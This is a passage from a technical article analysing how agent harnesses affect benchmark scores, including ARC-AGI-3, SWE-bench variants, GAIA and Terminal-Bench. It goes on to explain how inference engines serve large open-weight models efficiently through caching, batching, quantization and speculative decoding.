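That comparison doesn't hold up. The Strands run covered 25 games, which is the size of the public set, and *Schema* (2026), a paper on another ARC-AGI-3 harness, notes that the other two sets are not open to general academic use. The official score, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), is for the semi-private set, and ARC Prize tested the model only at high effort. The gap of almost 70 points therefore reflects different games and possibly different settings, as well as the harness. NVIDIA, whose own harness scored 100% on the public games with the same model, warns against attributing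 the difference to its system. The same problem affects the claim that Sol's 38.3% beats Opus 5's 30.2%, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

There is also no simple way to convert scores on one set into scores on the other. In April, ARC Prize described the public games as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's results on the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the earlier description. Anyone can study the public games in advance, and ARC Prize even released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The Strands result shows that public software is enough for Opus 5 to finish these 25 games, which is impressive, but it doesn't show how many points the software added.

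### What counts as a fair test

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles problems nobody prepared it for. A harness built by people who know the games adds their intelligence to the model's, and the result may not carry over to other problems. In ARC Prize's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness on a variant of the game TR87 and 97.1% with one that Fox and colleagues had built. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. A minimal interface also treats every provider alike, and ARC Prize believes a truly general system should need nothing more.

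OpenAI replies that no test measures a model alone. It trains its models to see their earlier reasoning and serves them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that removes it tests the models in a condition that users of those products never encounter. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since it also recommends that developers use its newer API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model). But its two settings contain no knowledge of the games, and the TR87 example is not an argument against them.

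François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. As The Decoder reports, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but not general settings available to every API customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. By this standard the Provider Adapter is fair, but the Strands harness is doubtful because its central design came from researchers who developed it partly on ARC-AGI-3.

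ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. The Provider Adapter score is the better guide for choosing a system. The Standard score is useful for comparing models under one set of rules, but those rules affect some models more than others, because a model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when a harness drops that reasoning.

### The same fault with open weights

In late October 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released M2, an open-weight model trained to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. Within days, the company noticed that many users were running it without its earlier reasoning. MiniMax (2025) published scores for both conditions:

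| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The losses vary widely. Tau² simulates customer service, where an agent has to follow a company's rules through a long conversation, and BrowseComp asks for facts that take many web searches to find. In both, the agent's plan and half-tested ideas may exist only in its reasoning. In SWE-bench Verified, much of the progress is in the code, and the agent can reread the files or rerun a test. This probably explains the small loss there, though MiniMax doesn't offer an explanation. The figures are the company's own and have no margins of error, so the 2.2-point loss could be partly noise, but a 23-point loss is much harder to attribute to noise.

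MiniMax traced the fault to Chat Completions, an API format that OpenAI introduced and much of the industry copied. A request in this format contains a list of messages, each with content and a role, such as user or assistant. The format has no standard place for sending earlier reasoning back. When M2 replied, the server separated the reasoning from the answer, and the harness saved only the answer and the tool calls. The next request was still valid, so the model did worse without any error appearing. Anthropic's format has a place for reasoning, but many applications left it empty for models other than Claude.

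To fix this, MiniMax added a field called `reasoning_details` to its version of the format. The server returns the reasoning in that field, and the harness has to include it in the next request. People who run M2 themselves can do this without MiniMax's server, because their inference engine outputs the reasoning as ordinary text. They can save it, put it back where the chat template expects it, and compare scores with and without it. They can also read it to find out where a task went wrong, or store it in a searchable log.

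Customers of a closed model have less control. They can retain reasoning only if the provider offers that feature. OpenAI's API can retain it if the harness sends the ID of the previous response, but customers can't inspect, shorten or repair the saved reasoning. Even ARC Prize could not see what Astra carried from one move to the next.

Open weights make the repair possible, but someone has to notice the fault first. In M2's case, the developer, MiniMax, noticed it and then helped the makers of several popular tools test and correct their handling of reasoning. These tools included Ollama, which runs models on personal computers, and the coding agent Cline. People who write their own harness have to check its handling of reasoning themselves.

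## Same model, different harness: how far results move

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded information the models needed, so it may be an unusual case. On other tasks, researchers have changed the harness while keeping the model fixed and found differences of zero to 48 percentage points. The typical difference matters a lot to someone with open weights. If a poor choice of harness usually lowers scores by one or two points, nearly any free harness will do, but if it usually lowers them by thirty, a downloaded checkpoint is of little use without an excellent harness.

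### Large effects

The 48 points come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a research project that runs agents on nine benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL's results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. HAL ran the same models in SWE-agent, a harness for repairing code, and in HAL Generalist, an all-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL Generalist. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively, and the gap for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, was nearly 48 points.

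Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with GPT-5.4 and the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They wrote three harnesses. The minimal one never retries a failed tool call, compresses the history or checks the model's work. The full one does all three and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. Moving from the minimal harness to the full one added 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other two models. On each harness, the three models scored within 5 points of one another.

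Outside programming, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant can answer only by searching the web, reading files and combining several steps. ReAct is the plain loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-actor-rater splits the work between three roles, one of which reviews progress. Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan before it gets any tools. On the harder Level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater.

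That figure leaves out a batch of failed requests. Anthropic's server sometimes returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read, which ended many attempts in the two planning harnesses. With planner-actor-rater, Opus completed only 82% of its Level 2 attempts. If every lost attempt counts as a wrong answer, its accuracy there is roughly

0.82 × 84% ≈ 69%

and Starace puts the gap at 14 points instead of 28. Counting them all as wrong is too harsh, but leaving them out assumes that they would have gone as well as the rest. The errors came from fetching web pages, so the lost attempts may have been on harder questions. The true gap is probably somewhere in between. Some of it may also come from the tools, since ReAct had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it had no text editor.

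### Small effects

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a corrected version of a benchmark of long programming tasks, is the most careful study to find a small effect from changing the harness. It tested three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three open-source harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Unlike mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode have tools for reading, searching and editing files.

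| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Dan and colleagues calculate that the harness explains 0.29% of the variance in whether a run succeeds, the model 2.65% and the task 31.7%. Most of the rest is variation from run to run. These percentages make the harness's effect look smaller than it was. Because a single run either succeeds or fails, task difficulty and luck account for nearly all the variance, which leaves only a small share even for the model. Averaged over the three models, the scores were 94.3% in mini-SWE-agent, 92.2% in Pi and 95.2% in OpenCode. The harness's 0.29% share therefore corresponds to a spread of 3 points, most of it due to Inkling's poor result in Pi.

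Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences between harnesses. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose their models. Zhang and colleagues summarize their experiment with two averages. One is the variance of a model's scores across harnesses, averaged over the models. The other is the variance of the scores within a harness, averaged over the harnesses. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 52.5, 56.5 and 65.5, with a mean of 58.2, so its variance across harnesses is

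((52.5 − 58.2)² + (56.5 − 58.2)² + (65.5 − 58.2)²) / 3 ≈ 29.6

On average, the variance between harnesses was 18.5 and the variance between models was 2.4, a ratio of 7.8 to 1. The same formula applied to the nine scores in the table above gives 3.7 between harnesses and 16.8 between models, so the model matters more than four times as much in that comparison. But without Inkling, the two figures are nearly equal, at 0.4 and 0.5.

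Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and such models can't differ much in any harness. They don't claim that their ratio is universal. They also count six rank reversals in nine comparisons, but three of those depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run in 200. Differences in points are easier to interpret than ratios like these.

That still leaves a gain of 8.5 to 13 points in one experiment and less than 2 for the two stronger models in the other. The most obvious explanation for the big gaps is that the harness doesn't suit the task. HAL Generalist has to work for every kind of benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their minimal harness poor. But mini-SWE-agent is also very simple, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well in it as in OpenCode. The limits on each run may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues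 stopped every run after 50 steps, whereas Dan and colleagues limited only the time. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Hu and colleagues found that Qwen models in mini-SWE-agent took between 31 and 90 steps on average. With a cap of 50, each step wasted on a malformed command leaves the model fewer to finish the task.

Saturation also hides some of the effect. A model that solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most 4 points from a better harness. Dan and colleagues also report results on the 51 hardest tasks, which leave more room for improvement. GLM-5.3 solved 43 of these in mini-SWE-agent and 44 in both Pi and OpenCode, so the harness still hardly mattered for that model. Kimi K3 solved 45, 41 and 45, respectively. Inkling solved 29 in mini-SWE-agent, 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of more than 20 percentage points between Pi and OpenCode. Saturation can't explain every small effect, because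 Hu and colleagues found a tiny one at much lower scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 34.3% of their sample from the original SWE-Bench Pro in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

Sample size is the bigger problem for Vats and Golev. They used only 50 tasks, so each is worth 2 points, and the 95% interval for MiniMax's 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18, which is compatible with no effect or a large one. Dan and colleagues could rule out a much wider range of effects. For GLM-5.3, their interval puts mini-SWE-agent between 2.6 points worse and 1.0 points better than OpenCode.

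The effect of the harness seems to depend most on the type of task. Hu and colleagues ran the same models in the same two harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro and ProgramBench. OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent was 2.67 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 8.80 on ProgramBench for Qwen3.7-Max, and 0.6 and 7.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Repairing a reported fault follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions. Rebuilding a whole program, as ProgramBench requires, can take tens of thousands of lines, and the agent has to decide what to examine and when to test. Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained their models specifically on repair tasks, which have been popular for years. Models trained this way would rely less on the harness to organize a repair.

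Comparisons between working harnesses can also miss an earlier problem for holders of model weights, which is getting a harness to work. In the study by Dan and colleagues, two of the three harnesses would not install on some of the test machines until the researchers patched them. The tools that Pi and OpenCode installed also conflicted with the grading software, and the researchers lost 13 runs as a result. Someone without the skill to find such faults would see only a lower score or no score.

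### Whether stronger models need less harness

If a good harness mostly makes up for a model's mistakes, it should become less useful as models improve. Figures that Hu and colleagues took from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are consistent with this. The OpenHands harness scored 13.60 points more than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.47 points more with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

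The stronger model had fewer failures left to fix, so a fairer measure is the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that OpenHands eliminated:

Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 13.60 ÷ (100 − 52.80) = 29%

Claude 4 Sonnet: 5.47 ÷ (100 − 64.93) = 16%

The benefit still fell by almost half. But the decline was much gentler for another harness on the leaderboard, listed only as Tools, which eliminated 22% of the failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 17% with Claude 4 Opus. These results also come from a public leaderboard rather than a controlled experiment.

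In Hu and colleagues' own runs on SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the oldest Qwen model to 2.67 for the newest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode made little difference to the early R1, helped the models that followed, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't use a complex harness and a very strong one doesn't need it. On ProgramBench, which is harder, only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode. The harness probably helps most when a task is barely within a model's ability, so a stronger model would benefit most on harder tasks.

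The GAIA results fit this account. Starace predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the harness, and this held on the easier Level 1 questions. With failed requests left out, the gap between the best and worst harness there was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus already answered 83% of the Level 1 questions in plain ReAct, so it had little to gain from a plan. On Level 2 it had much more to gain and was capable enough to use the help.

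The other two leading models gained less, with a Level 2 gap of 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5, so model strength can't be the only factor. Starace concludes that the model's family matters more than its strength, though each provider supplied its own web search, which could have affected the results. All five models ran with private reasoning switched off, which may have exaggerated the benefit of a separate plan.

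### Open harnesses and the vendors' own

In the best direct comparison, OpenCode, a free, open-source harness, scored almost as high as Claude Code. Hu and colleagues tested both on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Qwen3.7-Max scored 52.33 in Claude Code and 51.68 in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.76 and 52.48. Differences of 0.65 and 0.28 points, without margins of error, are no reason to prefer either harness. Even NanoHarness came within about 2 points of Claude Code.

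But Anthropic didn't develop either of those models. A vendor can train its model with its own harness, so that the model learns those particular tools and instructions, and the advantage would then appear only when the two run together. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENCYBENCH*, found some evidence of this. They ran six models in their own harness and in the agent-building kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, on long tasks such as developing a game. The scores are percentages of the grading criteria:

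| Model | Li and colleagues' harness | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's kit, while GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 in OpenAI's. The comparison covers just 10 scenarios and has no margins of error, so GPT-5.2's gain could easily be noise. Among the open-weight models, GLM-4.6 gained 10.6 points in Anthropic's kit and MiniMax M2 gained 8.6. Li and colleagues think their developers may have trained them for that kit. Kimi K2 Thinking lost points in both vendors' kits.

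Models also scored higher in their native harnesses in public results that Zhang and colleagues collected. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72 to 75% in xAI's own harness. But different teams built and ran these systems, and a vendor has an incentive to give its own model a favourable set-up.

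Newer tests don't consistently show models doing best in their own developer's harness. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) covers patent work such as drafting applications and searching for earlier inventions. Six models averaged 30.3 in Claude Code, 25.4 in Codex, 24.6 in OpenClaw and 24.1 in Hermes. However, Anthropic's Opus did best in the open-source Hermes, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in Claude Code than in OpenAI's own Codex. Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3 also scored higher in Claude Code than in Codex.

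*DAR* (2026), a study of questions about what a set of rules requires, reports similar results. GPT-5.2 did much better in a harness called Terminus-KIRA than in Codex. On one set of numerical questions, Claude Code was the best harness for three of the four open-weight Qwen models tested in it. Claude Code therefore seems to be a strong general harness for some kinds of work, and people who run open-weight models can use it too. However, they then depend on Anthropic, because they can't inspect or repair the official source code.

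### Access to models and harnesses

Using one company's harness with another company's model requires some translation between request formats. *Skill Roulette* (2026), which measures how often coding agents use the skill files available to them, describes how this worked in October 2026, with an OpenAI model running in Claude Code and an Anthropic model in Codex. Claude Code sends requests in Anthropic's format and Codex in OpenAI's, so the study converted between them using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

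Default settings can also distort such comparisons. By default, Codex ran its model at low reasoning effort and Claude Code ran its own at medium. Someone who switches harnesses may change the reasoning effort without noticing and attribute the result to the harness. *Skill Roulette* avoided this by keeping each model at the same effort in every harness.

The vendor of a closed model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, can decide which programs may connect to it and what each kind of access costs. An outside harness that works well with a closed model can therefore be used with it only as long as the vendor permits. Someone who runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on their own hardware doesn't need that permission. They can connect the model to any harness that supports a common format, and can keep old versions of both if an update makes the results worse.

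### The effect on cost

Vats and Golev's most striking result concerns cost. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, at similar pass rates. With Qwen, it was 1,147,740 tokens against 28,142. That ratio is hard to believe. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with Qwen and took about 18 turns per task, so its figure implies

28,142 × 24 ÷ 50 ≈ 13,500 tokens per task

13,500 ÷ 18 ≈ 750 tokens per turn

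In this experiment, the input that a harness resends every turn included standing instructions and guidance on four skills, and Goose also adds a list of the project's files. All of that would hardly fit into 750 tokens. The same calculation for OpenCode gives about 26,000 tokens per turn, which is much more plausible. Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a likely contributor to the 40-fold gap, but they still treat the gap as real. OpenHands and OpenCode report their tokens in the same way, and the ratio between them is only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

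Token use also differed by a factor of about two in some other comparisons. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with no significant difference in accuracy. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses. On SWE-Bench Pro, Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3.7-Max took in twice as many tokens in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro took in about a third fewer. No harness uses the fewest tokens for every model, so a holder of the weights has to measure token use for their own model. For someone who pays for each token or has only a few GPUs, halving token use may be worth more than an extra point of accuracy.

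The harness also affects how an agent fails, and so how closely someone has to supervise it. When Goose couldn't solve a task, it usually stopped without a solution. OpenHands more often handed in a wrong solution or used up its turns. OpenCode never handed in a wrong solution by Vats and Golev's classification, but with both models it ran out of time more often than Goose. Part of this difference comes from the experiment, which limited Goose and OpenHands to 40 turns and gave OpenCode only a time limit.

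### Automated harness search

To improve a harness by hand, a developer reads through failed runs, guesses at the cause and changes a tool or an instruction. Several research groups now have software do this. Zhang and colleagues describe one such system, Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness, as a search over the harness's code. The search runs as an outer loop around the agent's own loop. In each round, the software proposes a version of the harness, runs a model with fixed weights in it on a set of tasks, scores the results and uses them to choose the next version.

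Zhang and colleagues list a score of 76.4% for Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. They give no starting score, so the figure doesn't show how much Meta-Harness's search added. Lin and colleagues' experiment on a bash-only harness raised GPT-5.4's score on the same benchmark by 7.3 points, from 69.7% to 77.0%. Engineers at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, got a larger gain by hand, from 52.8% to 66.5%, by changing the instructions and adding checks on the model's work. They started from a much lower score, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

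Simplifying a harness can improve results. Vercel, a web-hosting company, cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2 and reported that the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. An automated search can also find such simplifications, provided it can delete code as well as add it.

A harness that fits one model closely may suit another badly. LangChain's harness scored lower when its engineers paired it with a different model. This isn't inevitable, since the harness produced by Lin and colleagues' software carried over to other model families. But a holder who switches to a new checkpoint should retest the old harness before relying on it.

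A small team with a model and enough time can run the search. Getting a set of tasks that a computer can score reliably is harder, because the search will exploit any fault in the scoring. Although Dan and colleagues started from an established benchmark, their engineers still spent 404 hours reviewing and correcting the tasks.

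## Serving a large model at usable speed and cost

An agent that takes a hundred steps sends its growing history to the model a hundred times. Whether someone who holds the weights can afford that depends on the inference engine and the chips it runs on. The leading engines are free, and most of what an engine does is meant to get more work out of the chips, which cost money.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

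An engine handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt. The whole prompt is there from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together, and its speed at arithmetic sets the limit. In decode, the engine writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all the active weights from its memory again for every token. The limit here is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory. For a single user,

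tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, makes a simple example because it uses all of its 70.6 billion parameters for every token. At 16 bits each, they take up 141 gigabytes, which fits on one NVIDIA B200. That chip reads 8 terabytes per second, so the most it can do is

8,000 GB per second ÷ 141 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

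The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 141 billion, and a B200 can perform roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per second. The chip therefore calculates for 0.06 milliseconds for every 17.6 milliseconds of reading, leaving its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. Many of the techniques below work because of this idle capacity.

Kimi K3 must read about 55 gigabytes of weights from memory for each token (104 billion active parameters at 4.25 bits). Sixteen GB300 GPUs, each with the same memory bandwidth as a B200, could read them fast enough to produce about 2,300 tokens per second for one user. vLLM measured 118 tokens per second on sixteen GPUs and 111 on eight. Doubling the number of GPUs barely increased the speed, so memory bandwidth can't have been the bottleneck.

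SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark of serving speed, describes a similar gap for the open-weight model GLM-5 in its *InferenceX Articles*. The firm attributes the gap to delays between operations. A conventional engine launches thousands of kernels one after another, and at very high speeds the chip spends much of its time waiting for the next one to start. Memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of GPU, but the delay before a read begins has not improved.

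### The key-value cache

In a standard model, every attention layer computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which all later tokens consult. The engine saves them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache needs

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a head is one of several parallel attention calculations within a layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With 2 bytes per number, that gives

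2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about a third of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 33 gigabytes. The B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and the weights occupy 141, so there is room for exactly one such conversation. The chip also has to read the cache for every new token, which lowers the speed limit from 57 tokens per second to about 46.

K3 avoids most of this growth because about three-quarters of its attention layers keep a fixed-size summary, however long the text becomes. Only the remaining layers store data for every token.

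### Sharing the chips among requests

The chip has to read the weights even for a single request, so it can use each read to process several people's requests at once, which is called batching. By the figures above, a B200 could do the arithmetic for about 280 Llama tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once. In practice, it runs out of cache memory long before the batch gets that large.

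The simplest form of batching waits for every request in a batch to finish before starting the next batch. This wastes much of the gain because requests vary in length. Suppose seven requests need 100 tokens each and an eighth needs 1,000. The batch takes up 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 token slots but uses only 1,700 of them, or 21%. Continuous batching replaces each request as soon as it finishes, so a new one can start at the next token.

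Paged cache memory reduces a related waste, which comes from reserving space before a conversation's length is known. If an engine reserves space for Llama's full context of 131,072 tokens, it sets aside 43 gigabytes for a chat that may use less than one. A paged engine instead allocates small blocks as the text grows, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs. vLLM began with this idea, and the memory it saves can be used to serve more users.

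But batching slows each user down. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Commercial "fast modes" use this tradeoff to sell higher speed at a higher price. Anthropic charged 6 to 12 times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, and *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) attributes the difference to smaller batches, with no special hardware.

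Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. K3 sends each token through 16 of 896 experts, so a batch needs 896 ÷ 16 = 56 tokens to give each expert an average of one token to process. Below that size, adding a user mostly activates experts that the batch wasn't already using, and the chips have to read those experts' weights too.

For agents, prefix caching probably saves the most. If the engine keeps the keys and values for the earlier history, it only has to process what the latest step added. In AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark of recorded coding sessions, the median request contains 142,000 input tokens and produces 444 output tokens, and more than 96% of the input can come from the cache (vLLM, 2026). That leaves fewer than 6,000 input tokens to process. Closed vendors pass on part of the saving. Anthropic, for example, charges $5 per million tokens for new input to Claude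 Opus 5 and $0.50 for cached input.

A badly arranged cache can lose most of this. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe a configuration for the open-weight model MiniMax M3 in which each of four groups of GPUs kept its own part of the cache. When a session returned to the wrong group, the engine had to recompute everything, up to 300,000 tokens. The cache supplied only 28.8% of the input, when it could have supplied 96%.

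The engine overwrites K3's fixed-size summaries at every token, so it can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy there. vLLM saves a copy at the end of each prompt and at intervals in between, such as every 32,000 tokens. SGLang's developers had to rebuild much of its memory management to support these summaries, according to LMSYS (2026), the organization behind the engine. On release day, vLLM left prefix caching off by default for K3, though it is usually on for other models. Anyone who did not turn it on had to recompute the full history at every step.

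### Smaller numbers and more machines

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, which reduces the memory they occupy and the time needed to read them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) compares two versions of the same DeepSeek model. With 8-bit experts and 16-bit attention, each GPU processed 18,471 input tokens per second or generated 9,087 output tokens per second. With 4-bit experts and 8-bit attention, those rates rose to 26,156 and 13,386, gains of 42% and 47%. Rounding to fewer bits can make a model's answers worse, so engineers have to test the quantized model.

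Kimi K2.5 came in a 4-bit format suited to an older generation of chips. To use it on newer ones, the hosting company Baseten had to unpack the weights, convert them to another 4-bit format and recalibrate them on data it had assembled for the purpose. K2.5's successor, K3, comes in a 4-bit format that spares holders of the weights this work.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a large model over many GPUs, so each GPU holds fewer weights and has more memory left for caches, which allows larger batches. The GPUs have to exchange data at every layer, and all of them wait for the slowest. Some experts are used much more than others, so the engine places extra copies of them on other GPUs. In LMSYS's tests on 72 GPUs, this balancing made decode 2.54 times as fast. But LMSYS had arranged the experts to fit its test data, and real traffic changes from hour to hour.

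The two phases also interfere with each other. When a long prompt arrives, the engine pauses decode for all other requests while it processes the prompt. Large operators therefore run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the cache from the prefill machines to the decode machines over a fast network. This lets them tune each group for its own bottleneck, but it requires enough traffic to keep both groups busy. On shared machines, an engine can instead limit how much of a long prompt it processes at each step. With a limit of 512 tokens, vLLM nearly doubled total throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the best case and made decode about 2.3 times as fast for the slower requests. However, the first token of the answer to the long prompt arrives later.

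### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up each user's answer, while the techniques above mostly help serve more users. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This pass takes little longer than producing one token because it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. If the draft model gave a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the engine accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output follows the large model's probabilities exactly, so the method does not reduce accuracy.

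If the draft model makes *k* guesses and each has the same chance *α* of acceptance, the expected number of tokens per pass is

*E* = (1 − *α*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *α*)

This includes the one token the large model always contributes. K3's draft model, which the company Inferact trained and published, makes seven guesses. vLLM reports about 4.73 accepted tokens per step on coding and 2.61 on creative writing. If those counts include the extra token, the formula gives an acceptance rate of about 84% for coding and 63% for creative writing, where the next word is harder to predict.

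On 16 GB300 GPUs, speculative decoding raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second, which cuts the time for the median agent reply of 444 tokens from 3.8 seconds to 1.2. On eight GPUs, the speed rose from 111 to 331. These figures are favourable, because vLLM's published recipe for the eight-GPU test uses only predictable text for the speculative run. If the draft model did as well in the 16-GPU test as on coding, where each pass produces 4.73 tokens on average, the 3.14-fold speedup implies that each pass took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one (4.73 ÷ 3.14). The 16-GPU speed for creative writing would then be closer to 200 tokens per second.

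The gain from speculative decoding also depends on spare arithmetic capacity, which a busy server doesn't have. In tests of DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 chips, vLLM (2026) found that speculative decoding increased total throughput with up to about 256 simultaneous requests, but reduced it sharply under heavier load.

### DeepSeek's system and the open copy

Early in 2025, it was unclear whether free serving engines could compete with a leading developer's in-house system. DeepSeek then published an unusually detailed account of its serving system. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the main figures from that account. In 24 hours at the end of February 2025, the system processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each server of eight H800 GPUs processed about 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, or generated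 about 14,800 output tokens per second.

DeepSeek put the cost at about $87,000 for the day, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Dividing by the output gives

$87,000 ÷ 168,000 million tokens ≈ $0.52 per million

and that pays for reading the input as well. The 545% profit margin that made headlines was theoretical, since it assumed that every token sold at the full price of DeepSeek's most expensive model.

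About two months later, SGLang's developers had a free version running on 96 H100 GPUs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) compares it with DeepSeek's production figures and with a profile, a test that DeepSeek ran under controlled conditions. The numbers are tokens per second per eight-GPU server:

| Phase | DeepSeek, production | DeepSeek, profile | SGLang | SGLang, partly simulated |
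|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, without cached tokens | 32,200 | 62,700 | 50,300 | 59,300 |
| Decode | 14,800 | 18,600 | 22,300 | 17,400 |

SGLang's 22,300 is higher than DeepSeek's own result, but it was measured on conversations of 2,000 tokens, about half the length in the profile. The fairer figure to compare is 17,400, which is 6.6% below the profile, but LMSYS obtained it by simulating speculative decoding with an assumed acceptance rate of 70%. The 59,300 figure is based on the assumption that experts are perfectly balanced. Without that assumption, SGLang's prefill was 20% slower than the profile.

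SGLang's copy also relied on libraries that DeepSeek had released for communication between GPUs, matrix multiplication and balancing experts. Atlas Cloud lent the 96 GPUs, and engineers from NVIDIA and LinkedIn helped. So an open project nearly matched a leading system within months, but it used the developer's own components and had access to hardware that most holders of the weights don't have.

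### Open and proprietary engines in 2026

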